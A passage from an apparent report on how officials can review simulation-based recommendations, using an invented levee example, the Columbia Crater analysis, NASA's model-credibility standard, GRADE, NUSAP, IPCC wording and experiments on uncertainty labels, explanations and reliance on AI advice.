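The paired design would suit people well, though. A river authority could give its officers two practice storms with the same six-day-old soil reading. Correcting the reading would raise the risk from 1% to 2% in the first storm, leaving the recommendation unchanged, and from 4% to 9% in the second, reversing it. An officer who rejected both recommendations would have noticed the fault without judging its importance. An ordinary catch rate would count only the second storm, so that officer would score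 100%.

### What an unexplained recommendation hides

Defenders of simulation can answer that an unexplained recommendation is worse because it rests on assumptions that nobody has written down, as the minister's view of rent caps does. If the levee system gave the officer only a recommendation to keep people at home, the officer would have no soil reading or date to question.

SIRIS offers some support for this. Without any simulator, the 13 models chose the right design in 20% to 37% of cases, when guessing would give 25%. All of them did better with the flawed simulator. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well with just the simulator's code and settings as it did when it also had the results, which suggests that much of the benefit came from reading the assumptions. A simulator's greatest advantage for a reviewer may be the ability to run it, which the models could not do.

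A computer can run a model like CovidSim 3,000 times with slightly different assumptions about social distancing to show which assumptions matter. Nobody could question an expert adviser that way. About 80% to 90% of the variation in CovidSim's predictions came from inputs acting separately, so changing one input at a time would probably have revealed most of the important ones.

This advantage came too late for the ministers who made their decision in March 2020. The program was not public at the time, and the analysis of its inputs, which needed a supercomputer and help from the model's developers, did not appear until February 2021. An officer who receives only the 4% is no better off, and may trust the figure more than an unexplained recommendation because it comes from 100,000 simulated storms.

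For the levee, useful reruns could be quick. If the model has 20 uncertain inputs, running the chosen schedule with a low and a high value for each would take 40 sets of 1,000 storms. That is 40,000 storms, less than half of what the system has already simulated that night. Running every combination of low and high values for each pair of inputs would take 760 sets, or 760,000 storms, so the authority might have to do that in advance. Even the shorter exercise could show the officer which inputs push the risk above 5%. Soil wetness would be among them if its range were wide enough, and the officer would then have a reason to look at the gauges.

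## How provenance and uncertainty are recorded and graded

NASA wrote a standard for recording and grading evidence from simulations partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. About 80 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spent the following week estimating the damage with a model, and they knew the foam was far larger than anything in the model's tests. The managers who decided that the shuttle could land safely heard very little about this.

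### What Crater predicted

The model, called Crater, was a single equation for how deep a piece of debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces it to a 1966 formula for damage by micrometeoroids. Engineers had tested Crater by firing pieces of foam and ice no larger than 3 cubic inches at single tiles. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger than the largest test piece, though engineers at the time thought it was 640 times larger. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed debris that large could hit the shuttle.

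Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result partly because Crater left out the tile's dense lower layer, which is much stronger than the rest. Crater had also predicted deeper cuts than occurred in tests, so engineers called it "conservative". But those tests used only small pieces and didn't cover this case, and the Board points out that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits.

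The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, so the engineers used a similar formula that others had calibrated with ice in 1984. According to this formula, anything that struck at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one of the debris paths they considered, the foam hit at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not break through, although some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning.

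The foam had critically damaged the front edge, according to Spaceflight Now's list of the Board's findings. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that in July 2003 investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at one of the carbon panels and it punched a hole about 40 cm across.

### How the warning got lost

On 24 January the engineers briefed the manager who handled technical problems during the mission. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that Crater had never been tested on anything so large. But the relevant slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the difference in size appeared only at the bottom.

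An hour later, this manager summarised the briefing aloud to the team in charge of the mission, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle, but said nothing about Crater's limits. The chair concluded that the shuttle might need some new tiles after landing. No one asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the debris strike.

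A better record might not have saved the crew. Before the analysis began, some managers had already decided that the foam was harmless, and they turned down requests for pictures of the wing. The engineers also concluded that their analysis showed no danger. Still, stating plainly that both formulas were being used outside the range in which they had been tested would have strengthened the case for taking the pictures.

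### NASA's eleven factors

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), numbered NASA-STD-7009B, is the current revision of a standard first issued in interim form in 2006. NASA (2026) has since drafted a handbook to help projects apply it. The standard covers simulations that support critical decisions. A project judges how critical a decision is by considering how bad a mistake would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The levee decision would easily qualify, because people could die and the officer has little other information to use.

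The standard grades the model and its results separately. Five factors concern the model as its developers built it, and six concern a particular use of it. The table combines factors with nearly identical definitions.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree of the data behind the model; pedigree of the inputs to this run | Some data traceable to informal documents | Most data traceable to formal documents, with uncertainties estimated | All data traceable to a representative source, and the significant data accurate enough | All data traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
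| Verification | Informal checks | Documented checks of every feature | Rigorous checks of the whole model; all important errors acceptable | Reliable checks of the whole model; all errors acceptable |
| Validation | The concept suits the problem | Some important results match a representative system | All important results match the real system in a representative setting | All results match the real system across its full range |
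| Technical review of the model; of this use | Informal and internal | Formal and internal | Independent | Independent, and reviewers reproduce the findings |
| Management of development; of this use | Informally documented process | Formally approved process | Measured compliance with the process | Measurements used to improve the process |
| Fit of this use to the model | Right type of model, but a new or very different use | Within the model's limits | Within the verified range, with minor differences from past uses | Within the validated range and nearly identical to past uses |
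| Uncertainty | Sources described in words | Most sources quantified | Effect of all known sources calculated for most results | Full statistical analysis for all results |
| Robustness | Sensitivity guessed from similar problems | Sensitivity known for a few inputs | Known for many inputs and some combinations | Known for most inputs and many combinations |

Level 0 means there is not enough evidence to give a higher level. A model has to meet every condition of a level to reach it. NASA also advises against combining the scores. A simulation with ten scores of 4 and a 0 for its inputs would have a high average of 3.6, even though its results could be worthless.

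In Columbia's case, Crater could have scored at most 1 for fit, because the equation applied to debris up to 2 inches in diameter and the analysts entered 6 inches. Under the current standard, anyone who uses a model outside its validated range must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect. Decision makers must also receive an estimate of the uncertainty, or a clear statement that there is no estimate, along with the analysts' qualifications. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam.

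The standard does not set a minimum score. A project chooses its own targets and must report any shortfall, so a manager can still accept a simulation that scores 0. The scores also measure how carefully people worked, not how accurate the simulation is. A team can document every input to a model that leaves out the most important process. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, describes an early version of the scale as a measure of the rigour of modelling practice that supports a judgement about credibility.

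### GRADE, NUSAP and the IPCC

Health organisations use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in the evidence behind a recommendation as high, moderate, low or very low. In 2021 Brozek and colleagues published guidance on applying it to models. Assessors consider whether the model is credible and how certain its inputs are. They lower the rating if the evidence is imprecise or inconsistent, or if it is indirect, meaning that it comes from a different situation. Crater's tests on tiny pieces of foam were an extreme case of indirect evidence.

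GRADE gives one overall rating for each outcome, whereas NASA reports its factors separately. A single rating is easier for an officer to take in at two in the morning. But if the levee system reported "4%, low certainty", the officer would have to read the explanatory notes to learn that the low rating was due to a soil gauge.

NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in 1990, attaches the grade to the number. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the levee, the numeral is 4, the unit is the percentage chance of overtopping, and the spread from sampling alone is 2.8 to 5.2. The assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree is a set of scores from 0 to 4 for how the figure was produced. In one version, data score 4 if they come from experiments, 3 if they come from field records and 0 if they are uneducated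 guesses. The same version also scores agreement among colleagues, with the top score for a theory that everyone accepts except "cranks", so two assessors could easily disagree.

Later users of NUSAP plot each input's pedigree against its influence on the result. Inputs with a weak pedigree and a strong influence need attention first. In a model with 940 inputs, like CovidSim, this could spare a reviewer from reading about hundreds of badly documented inputs that hardly affect the result.

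The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades uncertainty on two scales. Its likelihood scale puts probabilities into words, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Under the panel's guidance, confidence is not a probability.

Two probabilities can share a label on the likelihood scale but lead to opposite decisions. The levee's 4% and the 9% from the working gauge are both "very unlikely", but they fall on opposite sides of a 5% threshold, so a reviewer using that threshold needs the number as well as the word.

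### Why a probability is not a grade

Two forecasts can give the same probability but rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one river authority has records of 1,000 comparable storms, and water overtopped the levee in 40 of them. A second authority has records of 25, with one overtopping. Both estimate a risk of 4%. If the next comparable storm overtops each levee, the first estimate rises to 4.1% (41 in 1,001), while the second rises to 7.7% (2 in 26), which is above the evacuation threshold.

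The grade shows how easily new evidence could change the risk figure, and therefore whether it is worth getting more evidence before acting. A low grade doesn't mean the risk is higher than stated. The second authority's levee could just as well be safer than recorded.

A bare 4% doesn't show whether anyone has allowed for doubts about the simulation. A grade can show this, and it can help the levee officer decide whether to ask for a rerun with the second gauge. Some decision theorists would object that the officer needs only one number, because if the probability already includes every doubt, as when the hydrologist turned 4% into 6.6% to allow for a bad model, the officer can compare it with the threshold and act. The objection is sound for an officer who has to decide immediately and can't learn anything more.

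### What a provenance record contains

Someone has to base a grade on evidence, and much of that evidence comes from the provenance record. For a simulation that supports a recommendation, the record should include:

- the source of each input, when someone or something measured it, and every change to it since;
- each important assumption, with the reason for it and the name of the person who chose it;
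- the version of the code and settings, so that another person can repeat the run;
- the model's past forecasts and what happened afterwards, along with its known defects;
- any code, inputs or explanations that a language model wrote, and who checked them.

NASA already requires or recommends most of this. It defines input pedigree as a record that follows data from the source through transmission, storage and processing to the form the simulation uses. If the levee software records only when it loaded each value, the old soil reading from the silent gauge will have tonight's date. The record also needs the time of measurement, and someone has to set a maximum age for readings.

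NASA's requirements don't single out material written by a language model, which is a noticeable gap for systems like GenWar. A language model that writes a wargame's inputs may supply a figure that the commander never mentioned, and in the input file that figure looks like any other. The record should keep the original request, the name and version of the language model, and the text it produced. It should also mark every value that doesn't come from the request or a named source.

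A complete record can still describe a bad simulation. The record lets a reviewer trace a mistake but doesn't show which of hundreds of entries contains one.

### When good parts make a bad whole

Large simulations usually combine several smaller models, often from different teams or suppliers. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) reviewed several grading schemes, including NASA's, and found that none has a systematic way to judge a combination of models by grading its parts.

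Errors that are acceptable in each model can compound when the models are used together. Suppose the levee system uses one model for rainfall, another for how much water runs off the land and a third for how the river carries it, and each is allowed an error of up to 10%. If all three give results that are 10% too low, the simulated flow is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73% of the true flow. Each model has met its own standard, but the true flow is more than a third higher than the simulated flow.

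Errors can also arise when one model's output becomes another's input, even if both models have top grades for verification and validation. The first model might give soil wetness as a share of the soil's total volume, while the second needs it as a share of the water the soil can hold. If water can fill 45% of the soil's volume, a reading of 40% means the soil is almost saturated, but the second model would treat it as less than half full. NASA requires developers to record the units of every input and output, which makes this mistake easier to find.

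Barbedienne and colleagues note that engineers often lack the real data to test the combination as a whole, especially early in a design or when a supplier won't share its tests. They suggest adapting a technique from neural network research, in which researchers remove parts of a network to see which ones matter. Removing one model from a chain would leave the next without inputs, so engineers could replace it with a cruder version. The river authority, for example, could replace its soil model with the assumption that the ground is completely wet. If the recommendation changes, the soil model deserves a closer look. This would show which part matters but not whether that part is right, and Barbedienne and colleagues say that a full method doesn't exist yet.

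### A review sheet for the levee

A duty officer can't read a whole provenance record during a storm, but could read one page drawn from it. The sheet below continues the invented example, with some new figures. It grades each input on NASA's scale for input pedigree, although NASA grades the inputs as a set.

| Item | Tonight's entry | Grade (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Schedule 37, no evacuation. Lowest risk of 100 schedules: 4%, against a threshold of 5% | – |
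| Fresh storms | Schedule 37 rerun on 1,000 new storms: 4.1% | – |
| Rain forecast | National weather service, 18:00 today | 3 |
| Reservoir level | Dam sensor, 19:45 today | 4 |
| Soil wetness | Gauge A, measured six days ago, loaded 19:50 today; error not estimated | 1 |
| Rule for missing readings | "Reuse last value". A language model wrote the code; no named person approved it | 0 |
| River model | Version 4.2. Matched the recorded peak in 31 of 34 past storms | 3 for validation |
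| Sensitivity | 20 inputs varied one at a time, no combinations | 2 for robustness |
| Assumption that reverses the decision | Soil wetness. With gauge B, measured 19:30 today, the risk is 9% | – |
| Rival model | Older runoff formula: 3.5% with gauge A, 8% with gauge B | – |
| Grounds for refusal | (a) An input graded below 2 can move the risk past 5% by itself. (b) With current data, a rival model gives a risk above 5%. (c) The storm is outside the validated range, with no warning attached | (a) and (b) met |
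| Graded by | Audit hydrologist for the model; fixed rules for tonight's inputs | – |

The officer should refuse this recommendation because the sheet shows that it depends on an old reading and that a current one reverses it. The officer can decide this without knowing how wet the soil is, and can then order a run with gauge B, which would change the recommendation to evacuation.

The rival model is useful only because someone ran it with both gauges. With gauge A alone, it gives 3.5%, close to the main model's 4%. An officer might have taken this as independent support, but the two results are close because both models use the same bad input.

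The first ground for refusal applies only when an input has a low grade and could change the decision. An officer who refused over low grades alone would reject many sound recommendations because of inputs that hardly matter. Almost any result near 5% would fail if sensitivity were enough. Hwang and colleagues found the same difficulty when they tested language models, many of which noticed a flaw but did not correctly judge whether it mattered.

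A one-page sheet has room for only a few inputs, and its designer decides which ones to include. A thorough sensitivity analysis makes that choice less arbitrary, but it can't account for a process that the model leaves out.

### Who should assign the grades

If the levee software graded its own inputs, it might give the soil reading a 4. It loaded the value at 19:50, and if it took that as the time of measurement, it would treat the reading as recent. The same fault that made the recommendation wrong would then make the sheet support it. A second program that reads the same log would make the same mistake, but one that contacts the gauges directly would find that gauge A isn't responding.

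Barbedienne and colleagues criticise existing schemes, including NASA's, for relying largely on what developers report about their own work, with few ways to verify it. They consider this a particular weakness when an outside supplier delivers the model. NASA's grades for technical review address part of the problem. Level 3 requires an independent review, and level 4 also requires the reviewers to score the evidence and reproduce the findings themselves. But the standard doesn't require any technical review, so a project can grade itself and report a 0 or a 1 for this factor, which gives a manager a reason to doubt the other ten scores.

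Developers usually know best where a model is weak, so they could supply the evidence while people outside the forecasting team assign the grades and trace a sample of inputs back to their sources. The same outsiders should set the age limits and the grounds for refusal before the flood season, so that the authority can't relax them when it has to make a decision.

An auditor can grade the river model months before a storm. During the storm, software can calculate the age of each reading and use a fixed rule to lower the reading's grade. For example, a soil reading could drop to grade 1 if it is more than 24 hours old and nobody has estimated the error. The software does not have to judge its own reliability, but someone still has to test that the rule works when a gauge stops reporting.

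Independent graders will sometimes disagree, partly because the definitions are loose. NASA asks for "rigorous" verification at level 3 and "reliable" verification at level 4, which a reasonable person could struggle to tell apart. If two graders give the river model a 1 and a 3 for validation, the sheet should show both scores, since an average of 2 would hide the disagreement from the officer.

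## Whether provenance and uncertainty grades improve judgement

A review sheet like the one for the levee is worth having only if it leads officers to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones. Few experiments measure this. Many instead measure how much people trust what they read, but lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the information too much before.

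### What people assume when there is no grade

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials of evidence labels with 2,140 American adults. Everyone saw a graphic showing a 16% chance of catching or passing on Covid-19 without eye protection and a 5.5% chance with it. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence "high" and others "low". In the second trial, about a third of the 1,191 participants saw no rating. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

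| Label in the second trial | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

The "low" label reduced trust and perceived effectiveness, while the "high" label made no statistically significant difference compared with no label. Intentions differed clearly only in the first trial, where they averaged 3.47 with the "low" label and 3.85 with the "high" label.

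Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. The data are a little less definite, since average trust without a label was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". They also suggest that people may instead assume middling quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good. Either way, an officer who sees 4% with no grade will probably trust it more than one who also sees a grade of 1 beside the soil reading.

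A health agency may hesitate to publish a "low" label because it could put people off a cheap precaution that works. The levee officer can put a low grade to better use by checking the gauge. Participants in the trials had no such option, and there was no correct level of trust to compare their answers with, so the trials can't show whether the labels improved judgement.

Better presentation can improve decisions, at least when it tells people what to do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) describes an earlier trial of instructions for Covid home tests. Among people who read the authorised instructions, 33% failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those who read a carefully tested version. Unlike clear instructions, a grade leaves the reader to work out what to do.

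A low grade might also make people wait when waiting doesn't help. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review, found no systematic study of how uncertainty about existing facts affects decisions, but it describes an experiment by Tversky and Shafir. Students who imagined not yet knowing whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew their result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the choice. An officer who delays an evacuation because of a low grade needs to know that a better reading will arrive in time.

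### What "very unlikely" means to a reader

Readers don't reliably use the numerical ranges that the IPCC attaches to its likelihood terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each one was meant to convey.

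At the time, "very likely" meant more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%. "Very unlikely" meant less than 10%, but when the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate for it was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Some of these sentences contained double negatives, which may have added to the confusion.

One group could click to open the official table of meanings at any time, but this helped only slightly. Printing the range next to each term helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Later surveys in 24 countries and 17 languages also found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and that adding numbers brought their estimates closer to the official meanings. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that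 researchers consistently criticise the use of such terms without numbers.

Even when the sentence included the numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%. An officer who read the levee's 4% as 17% would evacuate the town against the authority's rule. Evacuating would happen to be right here, because the true risk is higher than 4%, but on another night it would be a false alarm.

The people who choose likelihood words can also use them inconsistently. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) tested weather forecasters in Southeast Asia and found that an event's severity influenced the likelihood category they gave it. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters also gave a higher warning one day ahead if an earlier warning had concerned a severe impact, even when the current likelihood and severity were the same. They may reasonably have thought that the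 earlier forecast was still informative. But an officer who reads "likely" can't tell how much the word reflects probability and how much it reflects the forecaster's concern about the damage.

### Deciding when to salt a road

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports an experiment that measured decisions instead of trust. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes what appears to be the same work in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting is worth the money whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%. Students could win a few real dollars by managing their budget well.

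Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others saw computer advice that always followed the 17% rule. The main results come from about 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. The table shows how much more their choices would cost, on average, than the best possible ones.

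| What the student saw | Average extra cost per night |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 |

Students who saw a probability salted 16% of the time when it wasn't worthwhile, compared with 26% for other students, and 77% of the time when it was, compared with 70%. They also trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate and the chance of freezing rose, they salted more, while the others salted less.

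The advice alone did not clearly help, although it was always correct by the cost rule. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students ignored about half of the recommendations to salt. But in the 2012 paper, advice combined with a probability gave the best results, which supports putting both on the levee officer's sheet.

Close decisions remained difficult. In the same range, from 17% to 23%, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. The few who reported a cut-off for the percentage put it at about 31% on average. Nobody had told the students the right figure was 17%, and hardly any seem to have compared the cost of salt with the penalty. The levee sheet avoids this problem by printing the 5% threshold next to the 4% estimate.

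Probabilities also did not help students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. These students trusted the better forecasts less when they saw them later. If this applies to officers, they may make little use of the improvement when a river authority introduces a poor system and then improves it.

The researchers had made sure the probabilities were sound, so freezing nights occurred about as often as the forecasts implied. The students also learned the outcome after every decision. A levee officer has neither advantage, because the 4% depends on an old soil reading and the levee may not face another dangerous storm for years.

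*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021) comes closer to testing a grade. In a similar task about cold nights, participants saw a range of possible temperatures drawn as dots, along with a rating of the forecaster's confidence. They used both, and chose more cautiously when confidence was low. Caution is often sensible when missing a freeze is worse than wasting effort. But an approver can't learn from a low grade whether an estimate is too high or too low, as they could by checking the levee's second gauge.

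### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A language model's answer can include a level of confidence, given as a number or through its wording. This is more like a grade than like the levee's 4%, because it concerns how far to rely on the answer.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

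Uncertainty grades improve judgement only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that recommendations given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 recommendations, but only 700 are right. A reviewer who accepts them all expects about 100 errors but lets through 300.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI system's confidence is badly calibrated. Both overconfident and underconfident systems led people to rely on advice at the wrong times, and people had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the system was. This helped them notice miscalibration, but they then rejected too much good advice, so their decisions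 did not improve.

The second result suggests that warning people about a bad grade may not make up for it. Participants learned that the stated confidence was unreliable, but they still could not tell any better which recommendations were wrong. An officer who learns only that the river system is overconfident has the same problem, while one who learns that a soil gauge has stopped reporting knows what to check.

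### Sources that people don't open

Provenance has a similar weakness, because people can find a list of sources reassuring without reading any of them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

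*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. But explanations in general made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues looked at whether people used it. A source can raise trust in general and still help a reader who opens it find a particular mistake.

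Developers also publish provenance for whole systems in *model cards*, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended uses. Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results for these too, with model cards increasing trust and reducing automation bias in some studies and having no effect in others. The levee officer could learn from a model card how large a storm the river model was built for and compare that with tonight's forecast, but the card would not show that a gauge had stopped reporting.

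### Explanations and the cost of checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explaining an AI's advice helps people make better decisions. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as people. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

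In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found conditions in which explanations reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong advice. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers suspected that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so they varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to use, and how much participants could earn. All three affected overreliance. In a difficult maze, a highlighted route helped because tracing it to see whether a wall blocked the way took much less effort than solving the maze.

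The two sets of results fit the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze makes the answer easy to verify, but a list of the words that led an AI to call a book review positive does not, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether the AI was right. Fok and Weld think that most explanations are of this second kind, and that many tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer.

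The argument could become circular, because anyone can claim after an explanation fails that it did not allow verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly avoid this by varying how much effort checking takes before they measure what people do. A river authority could do something similar by timing how long officers take to confirm an input with and without a particular display.

An explanation can also make it easy to check the wrong thing. For instance, a detailed account of how rainfall becomes river flow would encourage the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues suspected in their freelancers, because an officer could follow all of it without considering the soil gauge. Verification therefore helps only if it covers the part that could be wrong, and someone usually has to vary the inputs to find that part.

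### Which lines of the review sheet an officer can check

Fok and Weld's test can be applied to each line of the levee sheet. The table assumes that the officer has a clock, a telephone and direct access to both gauges. Some checks also require a way to rerun the simulation.

| Line on the sheet | What the officer can check tonight | What the officer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Whether 4% is below the 5% threshold | The 4% |
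| Fresh storms | The 4.1%, with a rerun | The inputs, which are the same as before |
| Rain forecast | The weather service's own bulletin | The forecast's accuracy |
| Reservoir level | The water level, by calling the dam crew | Very little |
| Soil wetness | The reading's age, and gauge B | Gauge B's accuracy |
| Rule for missing readings | Nothing | The description of what the code does |
| River model | Nothing | The record of 31 matches in 34 storms |
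| Sensitivity | One input at a time, with reruns | The choice of 20 inputs |
| Assumption that reverses the decision | The 9%, with a rerun using gauge B | The model's response to wet soil |
| Rival model | The 8%, with a rerun using gauge B | That the two models don't share a mistake |
| Grounds for refusal | Whether (a) and (b) follow from the lines above | The validated range behind (c) |
| Graded by | Nothing | The hydrologist's judgement and the rules for grading inputs |

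The officer can check something about five of the 12 lines without running anything. A rerun button lets the officer check four more, so it is more useful than several extra lines of documentation. The officer has to take the other three on trust on the night, though an auditor can check them months earlier by testing the code and replaying old storms.

An officer also has to take the grades mostly on trust, and can't confirm, for example, that the river model deserves a 3 for validation. But a grade can still help the officer decide what to check first, such as the gauge behind a soil reading graded 1. A grade of 4 suggests that there is no need to check, so when checking is quick, a mistakenly high grade is likely to do more harm than a mistakenly low one.

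The sheet could also make checking easier. It could show the two soil readings side by side with their ages in hours, so that the officer doesn't have to compare a time with the clock. The line for the reservoir could include the dam crew's telephone number. No experiment on flood officers supports either change, but both follow the maze result by making it easier to do a check that could expose a mistake.

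### Lay readers, trained reviewers and officials

Most of the experiments described here used students or members of the public recruited online, who may respond differently from experts doing their own work. In Schneider's first trial, people who were better with numbers responded more strongly to the difference between "low" and "high", so officers with technical training might make more use of grades than the average reader.

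Schneider and colleagues cite research in which panels of clinical experts were more likely to make strong recommendations when the evidence was high quality. In research on ice-thickness forecasts, experts made more economically rational decisions than non-experts and inferred more uncertainty from the same information. The format of the forecast did not consistently affect those decisions.

Experts may also want a different kind of explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who know more about a subject rely less on explanations of a single recommendation, because they can often judge from the raw data. They are more interested in how the system works overall. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants who checked an AI's marking also asked to understand its abilities and how it made decisions. They preferred to look for errors where they understood the AI to be weak,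 rather than check every answer. These preferences are a modest reason to list known defects on a review sheet.

*Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts* describes three European organisations that compared seasonal forecasts from several sources because they doubted the reliability of any one of them. Such comparisons need staff and expertise, and they can mislead if the sources share data, as the levee's two models did when both used gauge A. The paper's interviews do not show whether the comparisons improved the organisations' decisions.

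Weather forecasts and some IPCC statements come from simulations, so the experiments that used them are the most relevant to the levee. But participants saw only a probability, a temperature or a word, and could not inspect the inputs, change an assumption or rerun the model. The experiments on evidence labels, sources, explanations and displayed confidence did not use simulations of this kind. The maze is the closest to a proposed plan that someone can check, but a maze stays as drawn, whereas a simulated river may not behave like the real one.

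An authority could run the missing experiment with its own officers, giving some only the recommendation, some the recommendation with grades, and others both of these and the rerun button. Each officer would review paired storms, as in the SIRIS design, so that the authority could count false alarms as well as catches. The authority would need about 95 independent decisions on faulty recommendations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. Few river authorities have that many duty officers, so several would probably have to share the work.
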